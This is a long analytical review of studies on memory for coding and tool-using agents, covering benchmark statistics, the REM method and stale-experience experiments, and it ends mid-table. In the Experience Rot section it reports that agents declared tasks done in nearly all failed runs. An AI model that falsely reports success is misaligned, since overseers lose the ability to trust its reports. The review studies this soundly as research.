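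$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3-k_i)\,m_i, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i\,(3-m_i)$$

Rescue minus Harm equals the change in the resolution rate. If a task is solved in one of three runs both with and without memory, Rescue and Harm are each $2/9$, or 22%, even though the resolution rate is the same.

The table shows averages for five memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, Supermemory, Claude-Mem and MemOS (which is not the MemoryOS in VibeMemBench).

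| Tasks | History | Solved | Rescue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 harder | None | 35.3% | – | – |
| | Relevant | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| | Noisy | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| | Repo | 40.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| 50 easier | None | 94.0% | – | – |
| | Relevant | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| | Noisy | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| | Repo | 93.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to cause more failures but doesn't stop the agent from benefiting from related history. Rescue on the harder tasks did stay almost constant, which supports the second claim. The evidence for more failures is weaker. Harm rose by 0.9 points when they added unrelated tasks, but in the Repo history, which has the most tasks, it was slightly lower than with related history alone.

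The 1.1-point fall in tasks solved from the Relevant to the Noisy history is about one standard error, judging by the variation between runs that the paper reports. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a calculation that detecting a one-point difference takes about 36 runs on each of 500 tasks, or 18,000 runs. Each history here had 1,995 runs on the harder tasks. On the easier tasks, the rise in Harm from 2.5% to 3.7% is about half a task out of 50.

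### What two memory-off runs would show

Rescue and Harm would not be zero even if we compared two sets of memory-off runs. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the first run fails and the second succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, and the reverse is equally likely. Rescue and Harm would therefore both equal, on average, the mean of $p(1-p)$ over the tasks.

The paper doesn't report this comparison, but its counts allow an estimate. For a task solved in $k$ of three runs, $k(3-k)/6$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)$. It is one third if the runs disagree and zero if they agree. Of the 133 harder tasks, 68 failed in all three new runs. Across both groups, 76 tasks succeeded in all three. Between 41 and 47 of these were easier tasks, since the agent failed only 9 of its 150 runs there. That leaves 29 to 35 harder tasks that always succeeded and 30 to 36 with mixed results. The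 expected Rescue and Harm between two sets of memory-off runs is then

$$\frac{30}{3 \times 133} \approx 7.5\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{36}{3 \times 133} \approx 9.0\%$$

The Harm measured with memory, 7.0% to 8.0%, is about what we would expect from comparing two runs of the agent without memory. On the easier tasks, the same reasoning gives an expected Harm of anywhere from 0 to 6%, a range that includes every average in the table. The Harm figures alone therefore don't show whether memory hurts the agent, because a system that hurt some tasks and made results on others more consistent could produce the same average.

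Rescue on the harder tasks is 3 to 4 points above the chance level, and subtracting Harm from Rescue cancels out chance. With related history, the difference is 4.6 points, or about six more tasks solved out of 133. This is almost three standard errors from zero, so the five systems probably helped on these tasks.

The gain across the whole benchmark is smaller. If the 50 sampled tasks are typical of the 211 they came from, then across all 344 tasks memory would add about eight solved tasks with related history, four with the Noisy history and five with the Repo history, or 1 to 2 percentage points. The 29 other systems averaged 1.7 points more than the agent without memory on their 150 mostly harder tasks, less than half of what the five main systems' results would predict for the same mix of tasks.

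### Editing the right file

To find out what memory improved, the researchers looked at the 68 tasks that failed in all three new runs without memory. They compared the agent's changes with the developers' fixes for the five memory systems and a version with raw trajectories, each with three histories (18 settings in total).

| Measure | What it counts | No memory | Settings above that (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
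| File Recall | Files in the real fix that the agent also edited | 74.2% | 2 |
| Line Recall | Changed lines in the real fix that the agent changed at the same place | 18.4% | 13 |
| Edit Recall | The same, with identical text | 11.0% | 16 |
| Fail-to-pass | Tests of the new behaviour that pass | 18.1% | 18 |

The agent finds most of the right files without memory. With memory, it changes the right lines up to 4 points more often and passes 5 to 10 points more of the tests. It fully solves 8% to 14% of these tasks, or five to nine of the 68.

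Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers chose the 68 tasks. They picked them because the agent had failed them in the new memory-off runs, then used those same runs as the baseline, which lowers all four baseline figures. If the earlier counts are right, the agent without memory had already solved at least 57 of the 68 once, in the runs used for sorting. The File Recall result is more reliable than the others because memory did not raise it even against a baseline biased low.

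Memory does seem to affect the parts of the job where agents are weak. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes a benchmark in which general coding agents were good at finding files but covered only 14% to 19% of the lines that mattered. Searches that match whole issues to find the right file may therefore focus on something agents already do well. A record of how developers or the agent previously changed a particular function may be more useful.

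### Four ways to misuse a record

The clearest evidence that memory causes failures is the 115 cases that the researchers traced to memory by reading failed runs. The five systems made 3,420 runs on the 76 tasks involved, so memory visibly misled the agent in about one run in 30.

The failures fall into four types, and one failure can belong to several. The examples in the table are invented, based on a real task that the paper uses to illustrate memory systems. In that task, the agent added a `keep_attrs` option to a function in xarray, a library for labelled data arrays. The option controls whether an operation keeps the data's descriptive labels, such as units. The agent's first version lost the labels when the user left the option unset. A test failed, and the agent fixed the problem by keeping the labels by default.

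| Failure mode | What the agent does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Uses a record whose assumptions don't fit the task | Makes "keep" the default for an averaging function that should drop the labels |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage | Opens the right file, then adds the default to a neighbouring function |
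| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | Adds the option to ten other functions and breaks one |
| Failure to revise | Keeps the old approach despite contrary evidence | Keeps adjusting the default after a test shows that a later step removes the labels |

Misapplied transfer was the most common failure mode in all three histories, especially the Noisy one. It often occurred after the agent had found the correct file, so retrieving a record from the right part of the code does not prevent it. Compatibility mismatch was most frequent when the history contained only related tasks. A related record looks trustworthy, so the agent may not check the conditions the record depended on. Some newer methods therefore store those conditions with the record.

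Kim and colleagues observed a compatibility mismatch in their study of transfer between benchmarks. The agent retrieved the trajectory of a machine learning task and copied its commands into a task where they didn't work, which caused runtime errors. When it instead had an insight that advised it to inspect the code before adapting it, the agent worked out its own commands and succeeded.

MemDev-Bench's design may add mismatches between memory and code. The agent writes its own fix for each earlier task, but the new task starts from a repository that contains the developers' fix instead. If the agent's patch created a helper function and the developers solved the problem another way, the memory store describes a function that doesn't exist. In ordinary use, the team would often have merged the agent's patch, and the record would match the code.

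### Claude-Mem and the other systems

Claude-Mem, an open-source plugin for Claude Code, had the lowest Harm of the five systems on the harder tasks in every history, between 4.8% and 6.8%. After each command or edit, the plugin sends the tool's name, input and result to a background process, where a language model writes short "observations" with a title, the facts, a brief explanation and the files involved. If the step was uninformative, the model writes nothing. It also summarizes progress when Claude Code finishes a response. According to Claude-Mem's *Architecture Overview*, the plugin keeps all this in a local database with keyword search and optional semantic search.

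According to Claude-Mem's *Progressive Disclosure*, the next session starts with only an index of each observation's title, date and approximate length, and the agent decides which observations to open. In its example, an index of 50 observations takes about 800 tokens and opening one adds about 120, while loading everything would take 35,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

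MemOS had the highest Harm on the harder tasks in every history, between 9.2% and 9.9%. The agent can retrieve up to six records, and if a search returns nothing, MemOS repeats it with the relevance threshold set to zero. This might explain the high Harm, because the agent is then likely to receive records even when none are suitable.

Given the Repo history, the agent solved 42.6% of the harder tasks with Claude-Mem and 35.3% with MemOS, which matched its rate without memory. The gap is a little over two standard errors and is the largest among many possible comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that letting the agent choose from a list of titles, as Claude-Mem does, reduces harm. A-MEM also shows short previews and lets the agent open the full notes, and its Harm was between 6.3% and 7.6%.

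### Raw trajectories in the prompt

All five systems compress the agent's history. For the xarray task, Mem0 might keep one sentence saying that the function should preserve labels by default, while Claude-Mem might keep separate observations about the lost labels, the repair and the passing tests. Neither keeps every command in order. To see what compression loses, the researchers also put the complete trajectories of the earlier tasks into the agent's context in date order, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

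| Raw trajectories | No memory | Relevant | Noisy | Repo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks solved | 35.3% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 39.6% |
| Harm on harder tasks | – | 8.4% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Steps on harder tasks | 185.1 | 141.7 | 114.5 | 113.1 |
| Easier tasks solved | 94.0% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| Harm on easier tasks | – | 0.7% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Steps on easier tasks | 130.5 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

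The agent solved about as many harder tasks as with the memory systems, but it took about 34% fewer steps and wrote 28% fewer tokens than without memory. The memory systems hardly changed either figure. About half of the reduction came while the agent was editing, and it also searched and read files less often. On the harder tasks, however, it processed 16, 24 and 33 million input tokens per task with the three histories, against about 6 million with the memory systems. These totals are large because they count the whole context again at every step.

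Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent saves steps by reusing details that summaries omit, such as failed attempts, the order in which it inspected the code and test results. This explanation fits the larger saving during editing. But adding unrelated trajectories cut another 27 steps from the harder tasks, although these trajectories are labelled as containing nothing useful for the fix. They might still contain general knowledge of the repository, such as how to run its tests. A very long context might also make the model stop sooner. In VibeMemBench, adding everyday sentences also shortened runs, although they contained nothing to reuse.

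One way to separate these explanations is to give every version of the agent the same amount of text. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* did this for question answering by padding the compressed memories and the no-memory prompt with unrelated text until they were as long as the raw memories. Raw memories still did better, so their advantage didn't come from length alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test, which would need roughly 80,000 to 250,000 tokens of filler, depending on the history.

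The strongest sign in the study that unrelated history does harm came from giving the agent raw trajectories on the easier tasks. The agent succeeded in 146 of 150 runs with related history, 139 with unrelated tasks added, 135 with the Repo history and 141 without memory. The fall from 146 to 135 is about 2.6 standard deviations by the estimate of chance used above. Added length could be responsible as well as irrelevance, since the Repo history contains up to 35 trajectories. There was no comparable fall with the memory systems, perhaps because they give the agent only a small part of what they store.

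*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from raw history even when all of it was related. Its agents worked through chains of three to five bugs whose fixes overlap in the code. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, they solved 36.5% of 304 bugs when they started each one with a fresh conversation and 36.9% when they kept the transcript of the earlier fixes. For agents that kept the full text without summarising it, the transcript lowered the average from 40.8% to 39.5%. Only GPT-5.5 gained clearly, by 4.6 points on average.

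The state of the code mattered far more. ChainSWE leaves the agent's own patches in the repository, so a mistake in the first fix affects the next, and a record of the bad patch doesn't repair the code. When Jin and colleagues gave the agents the developers' correct code before each bug, the agents solved 58.9%. MemDev-Bench always starts from the developers' code, so its results don't include the damage an agent's earlier patches can do.

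## REM: when to show a past solution and when to remove it

Most memory systems do not manage a record after delivering it. The record stays in the agent's context even after a test has contradicted it, and some of the failures in MemDev-Bench came from agents that stuck to an old approach for this reason. REM (Reusable Experience Memory; Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, October 2026) also manages the record after delivery. It keeps a short and a detailed account of each past solution, shows the detailed one only when the agent runs into trouble, then removes that account after one turn.

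The test used SWE-ContextBench's Lite set, which has 99 new tasks and 300 past trajectories. Unless stated otherwise, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the researchers' own agent with a limit of 100 turns per task.

### What REM stores, shows and removes

A trajectory in the pool has 55,000 to 170,000 tokens. REM drops the output of the agent's commands, which shortens the text about fifteenfold. A language model then fills in a form with the files, functions, root cause, approach to the fix and tests. A program arranges these answers into a record of about 270 tokens with four parts: localize, understand, fix and verify. REM also keeps up to 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens, of the raw edits and checks from the same run.

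The prompt tells the agent to first read a file containing the four-phase record. The agent sees the old edits only if one of its own tests or checks fails, and only for one turn.

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) gives some evidence for holding back the detail. An agent worked through 200 easier tasks and then 200 harder ones, in a household text game and in a simple grid world. With raw trajectories from the easier tasks in memory, its success on the harder ones was 9.5 points lower in the household game and 7.5 points lower in the grid world than that of an agent that had practised only on the harder tasks. With general insights instead, it was 6.5 and 9.0 points higher. In the household game, the loss from raw trajectories came from tasks that the agent could not solve without memory.

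These changes make raw trajectories look worse than they were. In the household game, the agent ended at 71% with trajectories and 72% with insights, compared with 54% without memory. It gained more with insights because it started from a lower score. Insights finished clearly ahead only in the grid world, by 55% to 46%.

### One task through the algorithm

At turn $t$ of a run, the agent's context is

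$$c_t = q \oplus d^\star \oplus h_{t-1} \oplus \rho_t$$

where $\oplus$ joins texts, $q$ is the task, $d^\star$ is the four-phase record, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of the run so far and $\rho_t$ holds the old edits. REM leaves $\rho_t$ empty except on the turn after the first failed check.

This example adds invented details to the midnight bug from the toy example. The agent once fixed the bug that shifted timestamps for users in Tokyo. REM's record of that run has the file under "localize", the conversion to UTC as the cause under "understand", reading the date before converting under "fix", and two tests under "verify". When the midnight issue arrives, REM embeds its text, finds the five nearest records and has a language model choose one. In this example, the model chooses the Tokyo record.

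| Turn | What the agent does | Old material in its context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the file with the record | Record |
| 2–14 | Finds `parse_date` and makes it read the date before converting | Record |
| 15 | Runs the date tests, and one fails | Record |
| 16 | Sees that the Tokyo fix also changed a helper function, and makes the same change | Record and edits |
| 17–25 | Reruns the tests, which pass, and submits | Record |

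If another test failed at turn 20, REM would not show the edits again, because the gate opens only once per run. REM also can't undo what the agent did with them, so the change from turn 16 stays in the code and the agent's reasoning about it stays in the history.

The edits come last in the prompt because model providers charge much less for the beginning of a prompt if they have already processed it, and removing text from the end leaves the beginning unchanged.

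### Finding the right record

REM's 68.7% Match@1 is the highest so far on these tasks. LangMem, the best of the four systems that Zhu and colleagues had tested, scored 55.6%. Most of REM's score comes from embedding search. The table counts tasks out of 99 for two versions of the form, one that the researchers wrote and one that a language model designed from nine sample trajectories.

| Related record is | Researchers' form | Model's form |
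|---|---|---|
| Nearest by cosine similarity | 65 | 62 |
| Among the nearest five | 83 | 78 |
| Chosen after reranking (Match@1) | 66 | 68 |

Reranking led REM to choose the related record on one more task with the researchers' form and on six more with the model's. With the researchers' form, five of the reranker's replies were unreadable, so REM used the nearest record instead. The model's form may make records easier to tell apart, because only it has fields for the bug description and error messages. Rate limits prevented 33 of the 300 records in the model's form from being written, including the related records for 8 tasks, which counted as misses. On the other 91 tasks, REM chose the related record 75% of the time, though it also had fewer wrong records to choose from because of the missing records.

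The LangMem and REM scores aren't directly comparable. LangMem's comes from Zhu and colleagues' setup, which used an OpenAI embedding model and no reranker, whereas REM used an Amazon reranker. Cosine similarity alone still beat LangMem by seven to ten tasks, but a better embedding model could explain some of that lead. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues attribute the lead to the four-phase format, but acknowledge that running every system with the same embedder and reranker would isolate the format's effect.

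### Eight more solved tasks in 297

In three runs of the 99 tasks, the agent solved 27, 29 and 26 with REM and 23, 26 and 25 without memory. In total, it solved 82 of 297 (27.6%) with REM and 74 of 297 (24.9%) without memory. These runs used the researchers' form.

Pairing the runs task by task, REM solved 20 that the agent without memory failed, and failed 12 that it solved. If REM had no effect, the 32 disagreements would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, with probability

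$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{32}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.22$$

Even a split of 22 to 10 would have just missed the usual 5% significance threshold. The 2.7-point gain has a standard error of $\sqrt{32}/297 \approx 1.9$ points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. Detecting a true gain of this size 80% of the time would take about 12 runs of each version.

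Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues concede that the difference isn't significant and base their claim on REM leading in every run. But the runs are paired arbitrarily, since nothing connects REM's first run to the first run without memory, and REM's worst run only tied the best run without memory. If REM were no better than running without memory, it would still win all three runs about one time in eight.

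Part of the gain may come from fewer unusable patches. The agent submitted 21 patches that could not be applied when it had no memory, and 12 when it used REM. If the nine extra usable patches succeeded at the agent's normal rate, they would add about two solved tasks. The record may also contain the answer, because at least 25 of the 99 pairs share a fix and the form has fields for the files changed and the approach. The researchers didn't measure how closely the old patches resembled the correct ones.

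### A firmer saving

REM's effect on cost is much clearer. The researchers weight tokens by price, counting an output token as five input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of an input token. REM reduced the average task's use of weighted tokens by 17%, from 452,000 without memory to 374,000. The three REM runs ranged from 356,000 to 388,000, and the three without memory from 443,000 to 459,000. The difference is about seven times its standard error, although three runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

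Average time per task also fell, from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes, but one run without memory took 14.5 minutes per task while the other two took under 11. Something other than the agent's work, such as server load, probably affected the timings.

Writing the records also uses tokens. If the writing model reads about 7,000 tokens per trajectory and has the same prices as the agent, writing the 300 records uses roughly 26,000 tokens for each of the 99 tasks, a third of the saving. That share would shrink if the agent reused the records on more tasks.

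The saving doesn't depend on the old edits. With the four-phase record alone, the agent solved 80 of 297 tasks at the same cost as full REM.

### Unrelated and related summaries

To find out what in a record matters, the researchers gave the agent past experience in several other forms. They ran each form once, so the table compares it with the first run without memory and the first run with REM's record alone. The last column shows how much of the inserted text the agent used. It is the share of file, class and function names in that text that later appeared in the agent's own writing or commands, excluding names the agent also found without memory.

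| Inserted at the start | Tasks solved (of 99) | Weighted tokens per task | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 453,000 | – |
| Unrelated summary | 23 | 431,000 | 3% |
| Summary the agent chose | 24 | 484,000 | 53% |
| Trajectory the agent chose | 22 | 637,000 | 27% |
| Related summary | 23 | 378,000 | 46% |
| Related trajectory | 24 | 768,000 | 27% |
| Related four-phase record | 26 | 463,000 | 65% |
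| Retrieved four-phase record | 27 | 376,000 | 69% (three runs) |

The unrelated summary was about as long as the related one, which makes it a better control than the everyday sentences in *VibeMemBench*. It did not change the number of solved tasks, and the agent used an average of 0.3 of the 9 names in it, so the agent evidently recognised it as useless. A similar control had a different result in a web development experiment in *Cortex* (2026). Relevant instructions lowered the average pass rate of all four models, and for two of them, irrelevant instructions of the same length caused most of the same drop on their own.

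An agent that ignores a text is unlikely to be misled by it, so this control gives little evidence about the effect of plausible but wrong records. REM's own search retrieved a record other than the labelled one for about a third of the tasks. Comparing success on those tasks with and without memory would show whether plausible wrong records hurt, and would need no new runs.

The table also has no unrelated four-phase record. The researchers conclude that the format drives the gain, but it might help only by reminding the agent to find the cause, fix it and test the result. The agent solved no more tasks with the right record than with the retrieved one, which was often wrong. The right record was longer, with added warnings and test commands, and the agent took more turns with it and saved nothing. With the related summary, the agent saved as much as with REM's record. The savings don't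 follow the format or the relevance of the text, and with one run per row, the number of solved tasks may partly reflect luck.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues also report that, with summaries and trajectories, the agent used more of the inserted names in successful runs (p = 0.03). This link disappeared in the runs with REM's records. The link doesn't show that using the names caused the success, because a closely related past task would make both more likely.

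### Why the earlier gain did not return

In SWE-ContextBench, the related summary had raised the number of solved tasks from 26 to 34. Here the number stayed at 23, even though the model and tasks were the same and the summaries were about as long.

The two studies used different agents. Zhu and colleagues used Claude Code, which had also produced the past trajectories, so its summaries may have suited the way it works. The scoring may have differed too. If the second study also ran the existing tests, it would have rejected some solutions that passed under Zhu and colleagues' looser rule. Two tasks had no related trajectory in the released pool, and the researchers counted both as unsolved, which could have lowered the related summary's result by at most two tasks.

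However, chance could explain the gap between the two studies' gains of eight and zero tasks. In REM's runs, about 11 of 99 tasks changed outcome between paired runs, which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 tasks for the difference between two single runs. The variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies a standard deviation of about 4.8. By these estimates, the two gains are only 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart.

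A later test suggests that the true effect lies between the two earlier results. On SWE-ContextBench's full set of 376 new tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 19.7% without memory and 23.4% with the related summary. A gain of that size would mean about four more tasks solved out of 99, and each of the earlier results is about one standard deviation from that.

### When the edits appear and disappear

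To test the gate and the removal, the researchers kept the four-phase record and changed only when the agent saw the old edits. They ran each version three times.

| When the agent sees the edits | Share of runs | Tasks solved (of 297) | Weighted tokens per task | p, compared with REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 80 | 374,000 | 0.82 |
| From its first edit to the source code | 100% | 75 | 423,000 | 0.17 |
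| After a failed check, for the rest of the run | 56% | 74 | 353,000 | 0.08 |
| After a failed check, for one turn (REM) | 58% | 82 | 374,000 | – |

None of these differences is significant. The most suggestive is that removing the edits did better than leaving them in in all three runs. An old patch that stays in view could keep steering the agent toward another task's solution. Leaving the edits in cost the least, even though they added text to every later turn, probably because those runs were slightly shorter.

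If the four versions were identical, chance would still produce a spread this wide, from 74 to 82, about one time in five. REM's 82 is also probably a little high if the researchers settled on its rule after seeing such results. The version that never showed the edits came within two tasks of REM, so the gate and the removal may only prevent harm the edits would otherwise do.

A failed check is also a crude sign that the agent needs help. No check failed in 42% of runs. When one did, REM supplied more detail from the record it had already chosen, which was often the wrong one. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) instead uses a controller that learns from each task's success or failure when to search, what to insert and what to delete. The controller can search again with a new query when the agent is stuck. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6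 to 4.2 points over an earlier memory system.

### Weaker and stronger models

In the study, memory helped weaker models and hurt stronger ones. Five Claude models ran once each under every condition, and the table shows how many of the 99 tasks each solved.

| Model | No memory | Four-phase record only | Full REM | Edits never removed | Related four-phase record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 23 |
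| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 43 | 50 |
| Total (of 495) | 173 | 172 | 166 | 161 | 173 |

With the record alone, Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, and the three weakest models gained one to four tasks. No version of memory gave a net benefit overall. The token savings also shrank or vanished for the stronger models. The record cut weighted tokens by 18% for Opus 4.6 and 1% for Sonnet 5, but raised them by 8% for Opus 4.8, which took only 25 turns per task without memory and had little exploration to cut.

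Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a record of a past task helps a mid-level agent get oriented, but takes the place of reasoning in an agent that would have found the bug anyway. They rule out bad retrieval as the cause because the two strongest models also failed some tasks with the related record that they had solved without it.

The evidence for the pattern is thin. Opus 4.8's loss of eight tasks is 1.7 to 2.5 standard deviations by the estimates above, and none of the other four changes from the record alone is clearly larger than chance. As with CTIM-Rover, all the memory results for Opus 4.8 share a single baseline run. If the five changes were coin tosses, ordering them by model strength would show a single switch from gains to losses one time in eight.

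If the loss is real, another possible explanation is that an older and weaker model, Sonnet 4.5, produced the past trajectories, so Opus 4.8 was reading diagnoses that were probably wrong in some cases. Peng (2026) found a similar effect in *MemoryTax*, which tested questions about one long conversation. With the memory system Zep, three models scored 43%, 43% and 45% when they used a store written by the weakest, while the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 87% with a store it had written itself. Peng ran each combination only once, and answering questions is very different from repairing code. Testing Opus 4.8 with its own records would separate the two explanations.

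Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed on whether weaker models gain more from memory. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists several studies with larger relative gains for weaker models, but cautions that their setups differ too much for direct comparison. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which examined agents doing AI research, describes retained experience locking an agent into a direction that a fresh start would have improved on, which is one way memory could hurt a capable model. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), one fixed package of lessons gave the smallest model no gain on the SkillFlow benchmark and gave the two largest open-weight models 16.6 and 13.5 points. But on simulated retail customer service, the smallest model gained 13.4 points and three larger ones had no measurable gain.

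A newer result on the same 99 tasks conflicts with REM's more directly. In *Memorix* (2026), the open-source coding agent Pi solved 44 tasks without memory, close to Opus 4.8's 47, and did better with every memory system. It solved 50 with Mem0, 57 with OpenViking, 59 with MemOS and 64 with Memorix, which prepares a folder of past experience that the agent reads with its ordinary file tools. The 20-task gain with Memorix is far too large to be chance. Much of it could come from shared fixes, since 25 of the tasks share a fix with another task and Pi would fail about 14 of them at its no-memory success rate. But REM's agents could also reuse shared fixes, and the stronger ones still did worse with memory.

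Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues advise developers to run a short pilot of each model without memory to decide whether to add it. This pilot measures the model's strength, which may not predict the effect of memory. Running the model both with and without records would measure that effect directly, and three runs of each would detect a loss as large as Opus 4.8's about 80% of the time.

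## Outdated experience: why agents repeat what worked before

A record that was right when an agent wrote it can be wrong when a later run retrieves it, because the code has changed. Most of the evidence comes from agents that use tools such as calendars and databases, and little comes from code repair. Coding agents also call functions, commands and services, so a call that worked last month can mislead them in the same way. But changes in a repository are often easy to notice, because a call to a deleted function raises an error and tests catch some other mistakes. The results below therefore apply best to code changes that cause no error and that no test covers, such as a timeout setting that switches from seconds to milliseconds.

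### Similar tasks, similar outputs

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely agents copy their records. For each new task, the researchers compared the task with the past tasks the agent had retrieved, and the agent's output with the stored outputs. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs tended to be, a pattern they call experience-following.

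The experiments used three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path in 2,000 driving scenes, and one identified network attacks in 1,200 samples of traffic.

Similar questions often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying. A second experiment with the driving agent is stronger evidence. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved past tasks the same but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and the agent did better, so errors in the stored outputs must have caused the difference. The agent's new outputs were also stored, which carried the errors into later tasks. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between using its own outputs and using correct ones widened over time.

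The table shows success rates under four rules for adding records.

| What enters the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 100 to 180 starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that the known answers confirm | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

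Storing every attempt never beat storing nothing. The last row is close to a best case because it relies on known answers, which a working agent doesn't have. Having a language model select the records instead is a poor substitute, and on the driving task it did worse than adding no records. A repository's existing tests are probably a better way to select records, though they may not cover the behaviour the agent just changed.

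Deleting records helped when the judge was reliable. One rule deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and has done badly, on average, on those tasks. When results were judged against known answers, this rule raised success to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When a language model was the judge, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A second rule deletes records that the agent seldom retrieves. Used with the known answers, it shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points.

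In the 2026 version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues recommend using results on later tasks as free labels of a record's quality. This could remove outdated records, but an agent that mistakes a failure for a success would mislabel the records.

### When a tool changes without notice

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose experience was correct when they gained it but whose tools had since changed. The study used a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each built in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar's participants field is called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. The highest priority in the task list is 1 in one version and 4 in the other. The services accept outdated requests and reply as usual. If an agent sends `attendees` to the newer calendar, the calendar saves an event with no participants and returns no error.

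The agent first completes a task itself, and only successful attempts count. It then gets a second task of the same kind in the same conversation. The experience is valid if the second task runs on the same version and outdated if it runs on the other version. The third arm has no first task. The agent can always search the documentation and look up what the service has stored. The full study covers six models and 12,624 runs.

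| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete: a field or value changes, and only the documentation shows it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete: a field or value changes, and the tool's definition shows it too | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete: a number changes meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

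The gaps are many times larger than their standard errors, which are 1 or 2 points. Those errors treat the six models and the few changes as fixed, so they don't measure how well the results would generalize to other services. Xu and colleagues preregistered most of the tests that used complete documentation, but not those that used incomplete documentation.

The models behind these averages differed widely. With incomplete documentation and outdated experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, and the other four models in 0% to 2%. Without experience, those four had succeeded in 43% to 52% of runs. An agent that always assumed the usual convention would score about the same, because the tests used both versions equally. Outdated experience instead gave the four models a rule that was always wrong.

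The agents are hard to blame for this, because in these tests the first request stated the rule (for example, that priority 4 is the highest) and nothing in the second task contradicted it. A careful person might have relied on it too. The third row of the table is better evidence of carelessness, because the agent often wrote `attendees` even though the definition in front of it listed `guests`.

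Agents with experience seem to repeat what worked before because they stop looking things up. When complete documentation was available, agents without experience searched it before their first change in 25% to 100% of runs, depending on how much information the tool's definition already contained. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. In one run, a GLM agent noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

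Agents that checked the result usually recovered. Among runs with complete documentation and a definition that showed its fields, 97 used the old interface and then looked up what the service had stored, and 94 of these succeeded. Another 184 used the old interface without checking, and 183 failed. Agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

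When experience was outdated, more practice lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

### Conversation, memory file, retrieved notes and skills

In those tests the experience stayed in the conversation. Memory stores usually carry it into a new session, so Xu and colleagues also tried carrying it over as a file of notes the agent wrote, as the three notes closest to the new request, and as a skill (a reusable script with a note). Here, each second task needed information from the first, such as who "my review panel" is. Without the first task, agents succeeded in only 3% to 10% of runs.

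| Where the experience is | Valid | Outdated | Outdated: searched the documentation first | Outdated: first call used the old interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 24% | 37% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 34% | 27% |
| Skill | 91% | 61% | 27% | 71% |

Agents with outdated memory still scored 40 to 66 points higher here than agents with none, because agents couldn't do these tasks without memory. Code repair is usually closer to the earlier tests, since an agent can read the issue and the code and try to fix the bug without memory.

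Notes caused smaller losses than the full conversation did. Xu and colleagues didn't test why, but one likely reason is that only 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. A note that leaves out the interface can't give the agent an outdated one. The general lessons that Kim and colleagues favour share this advantage, though they save the agent less work. A skill lacks it because its script contains the old call.

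### What each remedy achieved

Xu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding something to the second task while the outdated experience was in the conversation. The last column gives model calls per task with complete documentation. Agents with valid experience and nothing added needed 2.9 calls per task.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
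|---|---|---|---|
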